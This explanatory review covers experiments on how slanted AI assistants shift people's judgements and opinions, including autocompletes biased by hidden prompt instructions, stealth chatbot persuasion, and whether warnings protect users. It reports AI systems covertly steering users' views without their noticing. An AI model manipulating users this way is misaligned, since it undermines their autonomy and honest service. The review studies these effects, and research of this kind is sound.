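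Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad. The researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, on answers from earlier participants, who said "more sad" 53% of the time. The network amplified this bias and classified groups as more sad 65% of the time.

Fifty new people first did the task alone to establish a baseline. Then, in each of 300 rounds, they judged the faces, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They switched 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed.

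Switching answers shows reliance on the AI, so the more important measure was the answer people gave at the start of each round, before they could see the AI's answer and copy it. They called 49.9% of the groups of faces more sad at baseline and 56.3% while working with the AI, a Cohen's d of 0.84. The share rose with exposure, from 50.7% in the first block of rounds to 61.4% in the last.

With human partners, people switched in only 11% of disagreements, and their first judgements didn't change significantly. But the human partners were less biased than the AI, answering "more sad" about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore added two groups and misled them about whether their partner was a human or an AI, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of thinking they came from an AI.

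| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in own "more sad" judgements | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points | 0.84 |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points | 0.49 |
| Humans | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points | 0.29 |
| Humans | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points | 0.10 |

The label mattered most for switching. People who thought they were working with a human switched much less often, even when the answers came from the AI. Both the label and the answers affected how first judgements changed over time.

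The middle two rows show why switching is a poor measure of influence. People who received the AI's answers under a human label switched about half as often as people who received human answers under an AI label, yet their first judgements moved at least as much (3.9 points against 2.5, a difference that may be noise). There is no sign that switching less kept those judgements unbiased.

Everyone in these experiments made a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and their judgements still drifted. Because nobody saw the AI's answer first, we can't tell whether deciding first reduced the drift. Deciding first probably protects only the current answer. When people then see that the AI disagrees, they treat the disagreement as feedback and carry it into the next round.

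Deciding first might even strengthen that feedback. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which students learned most from a language model's explanations of mathematics if they tried the problems first. Trying first could also help people pick up an AI's mistakes, although Glickman and Sharot didn't test this.

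### Is the drift a change of belief?

A first judgement is closer to a belief than a decision to follow advice is, but few people have opinions about faces they saw for half a second. The large effect therefore doesn't mean that an AI could shift political attitudes as easily. It may also have been reasonable for participants to learn from the AI if they thought it was better at the task.

An experiment by Glickman and Sharot supports this. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. Participants gave an estimate and decided how much weight to give the AI's answer before seeing it. An AI that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7 (Cohen's d = 0.28). In a follow-up with 50 people who used only this AI for longer, the average overestimate reached 5.0 points. An accurate AI reduced the average size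 of the errors in people's own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5.

People said the accurate AI had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measure both had influenced them equally. Someone who sincerely says they ignored a biased assistant may therefore be wrong.

In a third experiment, on social judgement, 100 people repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. One group then saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of them white men. When they repeated the task, they chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns didn't change significantly, and the difference between the groups was about 0.46 standard deviations. Participants saw no AI answer during the second round, so they weren't simply relying on one. But the second round came soon after the pictures,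 and Glickman and Sharot say it is still unclear how long such effects last.

To test whether people's beliefs have changed, it's important that the AI is absent when they make their final judgement. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people across four experiments to describe strangers' characters from their faces, first alone and then with AI advice about new faces. Stereotyped advice made the descriptions more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted gender stereotypes reversed the participants' original bias. Judging other faces alone first didn't prevent these effects. But the advice was visible during every later judgement, so participants may have used it without changing their minds.

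### Writing before the AI is available

In a writing task, the equivalent of deciding first is drafting something before getting help. Zhi and colleagues tested this with 393 people, who played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused. They read seven documents and wrote an essay justifying their decision. They could use a chatbot with access to the same documents for the first third of the time, the final third, all of it, or none of it.

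The essay score counted valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of the documents' reliability, with deductions for errors. One-sidedness was the difference between the numbers of arguments for and against the offer.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 | 3.79 |
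| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 | 3.34 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 | 4.41 |

Early help was better than late help when people had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes, those who started alone tended to write better essays. No two essay scores differ significantly at 30 minutes, though the reversal between the two time limits is significant. Working alone first probably requires enough time to read and think, so making someone in a hurry wait for help could lead to worse work.

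People who had 30 minutes and access to the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents and were worse at judging which ones were trustworthy than people who never had access. If they later came across a slanted summary of the case, they would have less knowledge of their own to check it against.

Late access also made essays less one-sided. Writers with late access made about as many arguments as those without the chatbot, but balanced them better. Before the chatbot became available, eight of the 48 people in the late-access group had argued only against the offer. Once they had access, these eight added an average of about two arguments for it that also appeared in the chatbot's answers. Writers with access throughout scored similarly low on one-sidedness, but partly because they made fewer arguments.

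This balance depended on what the chatbot told them. It drew on documents from both sides, and when one participant asked whether to accept the offer, it listed pros and cons. An assistant set up to favour the company could have given only the pros in the same final ten minutes. Almost a third of the people with late access and 30 minutes said they used the chatbot for confidence or reassurance, and an agreeable assistant could have made them surer of whatever they had already written.

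Zhi and colleagues measured the text, people's memory and their judgement of sources, but not whether the chatbot changed anyone's view of the offer.

*Timing Matters* (2025) reports a similar effect on text. In its experiment, 60 people either used a language model from the start or came up with ideas alone first. The ideas of those who used the model from the start were about 0.75 standard deviations more similar to the model's. They also produced fewer supporting ideas (3.9 compared with 5.6), although that difference was not quite significant. The greater similarity means that more of the model's ideas ended up in their writing, but it doesn't show that they believed those ideas.

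### Limiting help, or giving it only on request

Capping the amount of help is another way to preserve some independent work. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 students to write an essay with no chatbot, with unlimited use of a chatbot, or with a chatbot limited to three prompts and answers of up to 100 words. The topic was whether students should choose subjects that interest them over those likely to lead to jobs.

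Average grades were almost identical, between 88% and 89%. Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. With groups this small, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. The limited-access chatbot also had instructions to give general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas, so the cap on prompts may not have caused the difference.

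Even among students with unlimited access, most started writing before they asked for help, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when someone has an AI draft from the beginning. It measured the text, how students wrote it and whether they felt it was theirs. They wrote about a question on which people have real opinions, but the experiment didn't measure whether those opinions changed.

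Help on request doesn't interrupt a thought the way an inline suggestion can. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people who used a language model heavily wrote essays that were similar to each other and different in content from essays written without one. People who only asked for advice, or used the model like a search tool, wrote essays closer to the unaided ones. This comparison also concerns text rather than beliefs, and it may overstate the benefit of only consulting the model, because writers with more ideas of their own may have needed less help and would have written more distinctive essays anyway.

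Drafting first would plausibly protect opinions too. Someone who writes a draft first can see what the assistant changed. P2, who felt safe because the text remained editable, had no independent draft to compare with the final version. If people infer their opinions partly from what they have written, a text with more of their own sentences should also shift their opinions less towards the assistant's side. Testing this would require a one-sided assistant, random assignment to early or late access, and a measure of opinion after the writing is finished. The writing experiments here varied when or how much help people got, but none of them both used a one-sided assistant and measured opinions afterwards.

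### Asking a question instead of giving the answer

An AI can also leave the conclusion to the user. In *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) turned explanations of why an argument fails into questions meant to help people notice the problem themselves. They found that people were better at judging whether arguments were logically sound with these questions than with ordinary explanations. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* describes a study of the approach with 210 participants.

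This study measured reasoning, and better logical judgement doesn't necessarily change what someone believes. A person can recognise that an argument about equality of opportunity is invalid and still agree with its conclusion. Questions can also steer people. An assistant that asks only about the weaknesses of one side's arguments leaves users to reach the slanted conclusion themselves, and they may see it as entirely their own. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that designers should test them with users.

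In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that explained to people how its choice differed from the one it predicted they would make. In the experiment, which had 628 participants, these explanations improved people's later independent decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and didn't reduce accuracy while people had the AI's help. Independent decisions are a better sign of lasting influence than agreement with advice on the screen. To tell whether that influence is good, researchers also need to check whether the AI was right, because Glickman and Sharot's participants learned from both the biased AI and the accurate one.

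## Writing with an autocomplete that takes sides

Two linked projects had people write with a one-sided assistant and then surveyed their opinions, which none of the drafting experiments did. The first is the 2023 experiment about social media by Jakesch and colleagues, the source of the 0.2 standard deviation benchmark used so far. The second, published in 2026, shares four authors with the first and covers five other topics. The researchers also told some writers in the second project that the assistant was biased, so it directly tests whether knowing about the bias protects people.

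Jakesch and colleagues looked for an influence they call latent persuasion. It occurs when a language model produces some views more often than others, which makes those views easier for its users to express. The effect resembles people's tendency to keep the preselected option on a form. Unlike ordinary persuasion, it doesn't require anyone to compose a message to convince an audience, or even to intend any influence. A model can pick up a slant from its training data without its developers knowing, and the slant may be hard to spot because it can differ between users and products.

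### How the researchers gave the autocomplete an opinion

Participants saw a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and had to reply in at least five sentences. When they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the editor sent their text to GPT-3. About 1.5 seconds after the pause, a suggestion began to appear in grey, letter by letter. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

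A language model continues whatever text it receives, so adding a hidden instruction to that text can make its output favor one side. The researchers' server put an instruction such as "Explain why social media is bad for society" before each participant's post and sent both to GPT-3. But when a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model continued the participant's argument instead. So the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's last sentence, asking for one sentence "explaining why social media is bad". The server removed both instructions before displaying the text, so participants saw only a fluent continuation of their own writing.

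Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% when the model finished a sentence the participant had started. Participants who began their own sentences therefore kept some control over its suggestions, although they had no way of knowing this.

### What people wrote and what they thought afterwards

A separate group of 500 people labelled the sentences in the posts. Without an assistant, participants criticised social media in 38% of their sentences and praised it in 28%. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to praise it, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to criticise it.

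These figures come from a logistic regression, so the odds doubled rather than the percentages. If 76% of sentences had been critical, another 37% would have had to be favourable to match the group's average opinion score, for an impossible total of 113%. Doubled odds mean that praise rose from 28% to about 44% of sentences with the favourable assistant, and criticism from 38% to about 55% with the critical one. That is still a large change, given that people were free to ignore the tool.

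Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and in another quarter they mixed their own words with the assistant's. Only one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the assistant.

In the later survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On the full answer scale, this is the 0.22 standard deviation shift given earlier. The critical assistant shifted answers nearly as much.

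Few people noticed the slant. Even among people the assistant contradicted, only 15% thought it lacked knowledge or expertise. About a third of the people who agreed with it said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with a fifth of those who disagreed.

### Why writing time and remembered opinions can't show who is protected

The assistant influenced the posts of quick writers more than those of slow ones. The gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that taking more care protects people.

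But accepting ready-made sentences also saves time, so some writers who would have been slow on their own ended up among the fast ones. When Bhat and colleagues reanalysed the logs, they found that people with an assistant spent about 250 seconds on their posts, compared with 269 for people without one. Randomly assigning people to the assistant and control groups therefore didn't make the fastest writers in each group comparable. To find out whether taking more time protects people, researchers would have to assign time limits at random too.

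Haste alone doesn't explain the influence, because people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty for five sentences, still wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side by 0.34 standard deviations.

Prior opinion has a different problem. Jakesch and colleagues asked for it only at the end, after the assistant had shifted people's recollections. Suppose that 100 opponents of social media write with the favourable assistant, which converts 20 of them, and that 10 of those 20 remember having always been supporters. An analyst who sorts people by remembered opinion will count 90 opponents, of whom 10 changed sides, and will conclude that the assistant converted 11% of opponents instead of 20%. Opponents will look more resistant than they are because the most thoroughly persuaded ones are counted as supporters.

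The same flaw affects the finding that opponents noticed the slant more often and accepted fewer suggestions. The bias in people's recollections was fairly small, so those differences are probably real. But they don't show that a prior opinion makes someone harder to influence.

### Five more topics, and opinions measured in advance

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published their follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It reports two experiments with 2,582 people, both preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data). Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, and Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026), lists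 the direction of the slant on each topic.

| | Testing experiment | Four-topic experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topic | Standardized tests in education | Death penalty, genetically modified organisms, voting rights for felons, or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Slant | In favour of testing | Liberal on the death penalty and modified organisms, conservative on felons' votes and fracking |
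| Opinion survey | After writing | Weeks before writing, and again afterwards |
| Extra groups | The arguments as a list | A warning before writing, or a debriefing after it |

Suggestions in the testing experiment were about 24 words long. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the autocomplete added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

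On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without it. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which is plausible for a divisive question, the shift was roughly 0.35 standard deviations. That is larger than the 2023 effect. The newer models may have produced better arguments, or people may have had less settled views on standardized tests than on social media, which most of them use.

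The four-topic experiment also avoided the problem with remembered opinions, because the researchers had asked for people's views weeks earlier and could measure how each person's views changed. People who wrote alone didn't shift, while those who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side. The suggestions leaned left on two topics and right on the other two, so a general drift left or right among the participants can't explain the result. According to the press release, the shift occurred among people of different political leanings.

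Asking participants beforehand may lead them to try to answer consistently or guess what the study is about. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the evidence usually cited against this concern comes from only six experiments, all with fairly professional survey-takers. Here, the gap of several weeks should have reduced the risk, and an urge to stay consistent would have made the shift look smaller.

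As in 2023, most participants did not notice the assistant's bias. Roughly three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

### Warned writers shifted too

In the four-topic experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others in a debriefing afterwards. Neither group's attitudes shifted significantly less than those of participants who were told nothing. The researchers had expected that pointing out the bias would reduce the shift, since people mostly failed to recognise it.

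This comes close to the test proposed earlier for distinguishing persuasion knowledge from self-perception. If recognising a persuasion attempt creates resistance, the warned writers should have shifted less. They didn't, although Orchinik and Rand's warning before a political chat did reduce persuasion.

Accounts of the warning differ. Mor Naaman, the senior author, said in the press release that the team told people "to be careful" because the AI was going to be biased. Science News compares the message to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes it as a warning about misinformation. A notice about mistakes or misinformation would encourage people to check facts, which does little against a slanted autocomplete because its suggestions can be accurate, or at least defensible, and still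 one-sided. The team's summary refers to the assistants' bias, so the message probably did mention it, but writers can know that an assistant is biased without knowing which arguments it has left out.

### How much protection could the experiment have missed?

The warning could have helped somewhat without the study detecting it. The largest benefit the study could have missed depends on the size of the groups and on how much people's answers varied. Suppose that the 1,097 participants formed four equal groups (no assistant, assistant only, assistant with a warning, and assistant with a debriefing), that answers had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and that the assistant shifted unwarned writers by 0.45 points. The standard error of the difference between warned and unwarned writers is then 1.3 × √(2/274), or 0.11 points. If people's answers correlate at 0.8 with their answers to the earlier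 survey, adjusting for that survey reduces the standard error to about 0.07 points.

The table shows the largest reduction inside each result's 95% confidence interval, for two results that would both count as "no significant effect".

| Reduction measured in the experiment | Largest plausible reduction, ignoring earlier answers | Largest plausible reduction, adjusting for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 points (about half the shift) | 0.13 points (about 30%) |
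| 0.10 points | 0.32 points (about 70%) | 0.23 points (about half) |

On these assumptions, the experiment is good evidence that a warning doesn't remove nearly all of the influence, but only weak evidence that it doesn't remove a quarter. Naaman summarized the result as "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" the influence, which fits a null result of this size better.

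Even a 30% reduction would leave most of the shift in place. For someone who relies on knowing that an assistant is slanted, the practical conclusion is about the same whether this warning had a small effect or none.

### Why a warning might fail here

Timing is one possible explanation, because people got the warning once, before the task, as in Skitka's flight simulation. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning may work only if it appears alongside the biased suggestions.

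An experiment with ordinary assistants gives some reason to doubt that better timing is enough. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 669 people write political opinions and then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up message immediately before editing, and again before choosing which version they preferred. One version of the message told them that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme, which writers in an earlier study had said they didn't want. Without any message, people edited the AI's text 23% of the time, and none of the messages changed that rate significantly. Nor did they detectably change how often people preferred the AI's version to their own. These results cover what people did with the text, not whether their beliefs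 changed.

Another possibility is that people believed the warning but thought it didn't apply to them. Most participants in the 2026 experiments were sure that the assistant hadn't influenced them. Someone who remembers agreeing with each suggestion for good reasons sees nothing to correct, even after being told that the suggestions were slanted. This would also explain why the debriefing failed. People who did want to correct their answer would have had to guess how far the assistant had moved them, which is hard without a record of what they thought before.

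A third possibility is that people barely read the warning. The attitude shift alone doesn't show whether they understood it and were influenced anyway or clicked past it. The two cases call for different remedies, since a warning that people click past could be made harder to skip.

### New arguments, one-sided recall, or reading one's own opinion

It isn't clear how the suggestions change attitudes, which makes the warning's failure harder to understand. The simplest explanation is that they contain arguments people hadn't considered. To test this, one group in the testing experiment got the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, with no autocomplete. Their attitudes moved less than those of people who got suggestions while writing.

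If the three groups were equal, with about 495 people each, and answers again had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, a gap between two of them would need to be at least 0.16 points to be statistically significant, or about a third of the whole shift. So unless the researchers' analysis was considerably more precise than this, at least a third of the measured effect came from something other than having the arguments available.

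Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. The comparison is consistent with that, but the list and the autocomplete differed in other ways. People saw the list once, before they started writing, and could skim it. The autocomplete kept offering arguments when writers paused to think, and fitted each one to the sentence they were working on. A list that stayed beside the editor and updated as people wrote would be a fairer comparison. Reading alone can have some effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw one-sided AI summaries above or among search results reported attitudes closer to the summaries' position than people who saw none.

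Jakesch and colleagues had offered a different argument against the new-information account. They would expect good arguments to convince people gradually, but the assistant affected people's posts from the first sentence. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the first sentence may reflect the first suggestion, whether or not the writer believes it yet. The posts therefore can't show when people changed their minds.

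Self-perception, the idea that writers infer their opinions from their own text, fits the list's weaker effect, since the list put no words into anyone's essay. But about 30% of participants in the testing experiment accepted no suggested words, and Dolan and Scientific American both report that these participants' attitudes shifted too. They can't have inferred their opinions from the assistant's sentences, because they wrote every word themselves.

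Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". Read literally, this could mean only that the average shift remained when the analysis included those participants, who may not have moved at all. Even if their attitudes did differ from the control group's, the comparison wouldn't be randomised, because people choose whether to accept suggestions. In this case, the bias probably makes the assistant's effect look smaller. Opponents of standardized tests are more likely to refuse suggestions that praise the tests, so the refusers should have looked less favourable to testing than the control group even if the assistant had no effect. If they were more favourable instead, that would be fairly convincing evidence of influence.

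A modified self-perception account could still hold. The refusers read the suggestions, and may have written more about the benefits of testing in their own words. In the 2023 logs, Bhat and colleagues found that people who saw a suggestion on a topic were more likely to write about that topic themselves, even excluding the text they had accepted. Writers could then infer an opinion from their own slanted sentences. The refusers do seem to rule out the version in which people are influenced only by the sentences they accept.

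The remaining possible explanation is that suggestions change what comes to mind, which psychologists call biased scanning. Someone who has just spent five minutes reading, extending or rejecting arguments for testing will find those arguments easier to recall when asked for their overall view in a survey. This can happen even if they already knew the arguments and don't accept them. A warning might not help, because knowing why an argument came to mind doesn't make opposing arguments easier to recall.

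| Explanation | The same arguments as a list | People who accept no suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Should move attitudes about as much, if people read it | Should move |
| Self-perception | Should move attitudes less | Should move only if their own sentences become slanted |
| One-sided recall | Should move attitudes less, because people read it earlier and only once | Should move |
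| Reported result | Moved attitudes less | Moved |

One-sided recall fits both results most easily, but Williams-Ceci acknowledges that neither experiment was designed to identify the mechanism. Several mechanisms could also operate at once. A cleaner test would show everyone the same suggestions while they write, but randomly prevent half of them from accepting suggestions with the tab key. If both groups' attitudes moved equally, accepting text would be irrelevant to the shift. Researchers could also ask some writers to list arguments for the other side before the survey. That should shrink the shift if recall is the cause, and it would be a more practical remedy than a warning.

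If recall is the cause, the shift may also be short-lived. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found a similar pattern with chatbots instructed not to take sides. They asked 200 people to write advice on three real dilemmas, each setting someone's own interests against obligations to others. For the second dilemma, 150 talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. On a questionnaire straight afterwards, the chatbot users gave more weight than the readers to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

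Rahman and colleagues measured broad values, so their result may not apply to views on a policy. Still, it shows that a survey taken in the same sitting can detect an effect that is nearly gone one task later. The 2023 and 2026 autocomplete experiments both relied on such surveys, so neither shows that a writer who shifted on the death penalty still held the new view the following week.

### Were participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear?

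People in experiments sometimes guess the purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want, called a demand effect. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. In the testing experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues placed the opinion question among others on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

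Broader evidence also suggests that demand effects are small in online surveys. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with over 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis didn't consistently change them.

*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the same Columbia University statistics blog as the sample-size rule, discusses the less reassuring possibility that participants don't act on researchers' hints because they don't read them. This would protect the main result of the autocomplete experiments, since people who miss the hints can't be acting on them to please the researchers. But it would weaken the result about warnings. Participants who ignore a sentence explaining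 a study's purpose may also ignore one explaining that the assistant is biased, so the experiments would be weaker evidence that warnings fail when people pay attention to them.

The warned groups also provide some evidence about demand effects. People who have just learned that an assistant is biased can guess that the researchers are interested in its influence, and most would probably rather appear independent than gullible. That should have made the shift smaller in the warned and debriefed groups. It was not significantly smaller, which suggests that participants either weren't managing their image or hadn't taken in the message.

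### Paid strangers and deliberately biased models

The 2023 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and six in ten leaned liberal. They had little reason to care about their post. People writing to a friend or an employer might resist more because they will have to stand by what they said, or less because they are used to their email program and see no reason to suspect it. Slower writers were influenced too, so hurried participants probably don't account for the whole effect, but that doesn't show how large the effect would be in real correspondence.

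A more basic objection is that the researchers built an unusually biased assistant. In the press release, Naaman recalls that people asked of the earlier project why an AI would be "purposefully biased", and says that deliberate bias has since become very plausible. That answers the objection that the experiment is irrelevant, but leaves open what a mildly slanted assistant does.

Evidence on milder slants mostly concerns what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) studied people writing stories with predictive text that suggested characters who fitted or defied gender stereotypes. Suggestions that always followed the stereotype made the stories only slightly more stereotyped, if at all, than stories written without help. Suggestions that always went against it had more effect, but the stories still contained more stereotypical characters than counter-stereotypical ones. An assistant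 can't change much if it suggests what people would have written anyway, so a model that leans towards the majority view may affect its users' text less than these experiments suggest. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in students' writing, describes earlier findings as mixed on whether a model's bias carries over into co-written text.

Jakesch and colleagues point out that their design could also underestimate the influence of real assistants. Participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while people use commercial ones every day. Millions of people may share the same model, and others read what they write with it. The best evidence so far on whether small daily effects add up comes from chat rather than autocomplete.

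*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI assistant subtly promoted a position while people used it for ordinary tasks. The researchers first confirmed that the usual laboratory method, a single open attempt to persuade people in a chat, changed views; the shift was 0.36 standard deviations. They estimated that eight weeks of stealth persuasion would have changed the vote on a proposal by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

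One explanation the researchers consider is that people rarely had a conversation in which the persuasion came up. The same would apply to an autocomplete, which mostly finishes sentences about meetings and deliveries. An essay experiment measures the effect of writing about a contested issue with a slanted assistant, which most people seldom do. A small average effect could still matter politically. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". An effect at the upper end of that interval would decide many close votes.

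## Editing AI text and feeling in control

Warnings didn't detectably protect the autocomplete writers, but P2's confidence came from being able to change or delete any sentence. Some writers did remove claims they rejected. But editing protects their opinions only if they notice what needs changing, and a writer who feels in control may not check carefully.

The research on editing covers three outcomes that can change independently: the opinion a text expresses, whether the writer feels the text is their own, and the writer's own opinion afterwards. For example, a text can express a stronger opinion than its writer holds, and a writer can feel that a text is their own when an AI produced much of it. Most of the studies measure the text or the feeling of ownership.

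### How authors turn into editors

Bhat and colleagues call the pattern they found in their 19 interviews reactive writing, and divide it into three steps.

The assistant first draws the writer's attention. Its suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, which is often when a writer is planning the next sentence. P6, a trained writer, described stopping to compose a thought and ending up reading instead. Logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment fit this account. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. Judging by their pauses, writers in the control group would have had suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds if they had used the assistant. Writers with the assistant presumably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading. They took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner.

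The writer then decides whether to include the suggestion. Most interviewees asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which is much easier to answer than what they thought about social media. P7 accepted sentences because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Suppose an evenly divided writer would agree with eight out of ten arguments for social media and eight out of ten against it. If the assistant offers only arguments against it, the writer will agree with most of them and produce a critical essay without accepting any sentence they disagree with.

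Finally, the writer personalises the text by shortening it, swapping in familiar words or adding an example from their own life. These edits usually leave the idea intact. P15 described the result as the same ideas "just written differently". Even an edit to the substance can fail to do what the writer intended. P7 wasn't sure that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from a suggestion that it was, overall, good for society. Bhat and colleagues count this as a more qualified claim, but deleting the word made the claim, if anything, less qualified.

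Personalising AI text may itself persuade the writer. Bhat and colleagues cite research on self-persuasion, in which arguments that people develop themselves influence them more than arguments they are given. If that applies to AI suggestions, a writer who works hard to personalise one could come to believe it more than a writer who pastes it in. The interviews can't test this, because nobody compared the interviewees' opinions with those of people who edited less.

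### Did the suggestions choose the topics?

Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and keeping in touch with family. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' essays. Across all topics and both assistants, a topic's frequency in the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its frequency in the essays.

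The link between suggestions on a topic and how much people wrote about it was weaker, but still present, in the words they typed themselves. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the essay, about two of which the writer typed. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 65% higher odds of writing about it themselves.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the model continued whatever the writer had started. Someone who began a sentence about bullying got suggestions about bullying, so the topic could have come from the writer. Some topics are also so popular that they would be common in both the suggestions and the essays even if nobody read the suggestions.

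Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids both problems. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to harms than the control group did, and people with the favourable assistant devoted more to benefits. But those essays include text they accepted from the assistant. The best evidence that suggestions also redirected people's own thinking comes from the interviews, where one participant (P16) said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech by themselves.

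### Why the power to delete makes accepting easier

Several interviewees treated a suggestion as a draft they could fix later, so accepting one felt like a small decision. P10 called suggestions "more like a default". If suggestions are easy to delete, users have little reason to check them closely before accepting them, and they put off checking until a later review that may never happen.

P1 and P2 both became less careful. After about four sentences, they began to trust the assistant enough to press tab before reading the whole suggestion. P2 was counting on being able to take text back later, which would have meant reading it properly at some point.

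Rejecting some suggestions can also falsely reassure users. P7 had chosen not to use some of the assistant's suggestions, and so denied that it had influenced their writing. Turning down the weak or off-topic ones shows that P7 used judgement, but the ones P7 kept may still have had an effect.

All of this evidence comes from people's own accounts of their reasons. Being able to edit the text plausibly made them more willing to accept it, but everyone in the study could edit, so there is no comparison group. In the large essay-writing replication by Vaidis and colleagues, a sense of free choice made no significant difference to attitudes, which is another reason not to assume that feeling in control increases belief change.

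### The writers who resisted

Three of the 19 interviewees, P5, P6 and P17, found the assistant mainly intrusive. P5 noticed that its suggestions favoured a positive view, P17 thought its ideas were average, and P6 disliked the direction it took the piece. P6 began typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. This was probably the most effective defence anyone in the study found, but it meant writing without the tool.

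When the assistant praised social media, P5 wanted to replace its text with something much more negative, and P12 wrote about the suggested topic from the opposite side. Their essays opposed the assistant's view but still dealt with the points it had raised. Bhat and colleagues compare this to news organisations' power to influence which issues people think about, even when they can't control what people conclude.

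P5 and P12 disagreed with the assistant's view before they resisted it, so their resistance doesn't show that noticing a slant protects someone who is undecided or mildly agrees with it. Arguing against the suggestions may also have pushed their opinions further from the assistant's view, which would be an influence the assistant's designers didn't intend.

### Asked to edit until the text was right

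People in autocomplete studies end up editing AI text without being asked to, but Röttger and colleagues made editing the task. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults each gave opinions on three political proposals from a pool of 100. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for them, based on their rating, their reasons or their full paragraph. Participants had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

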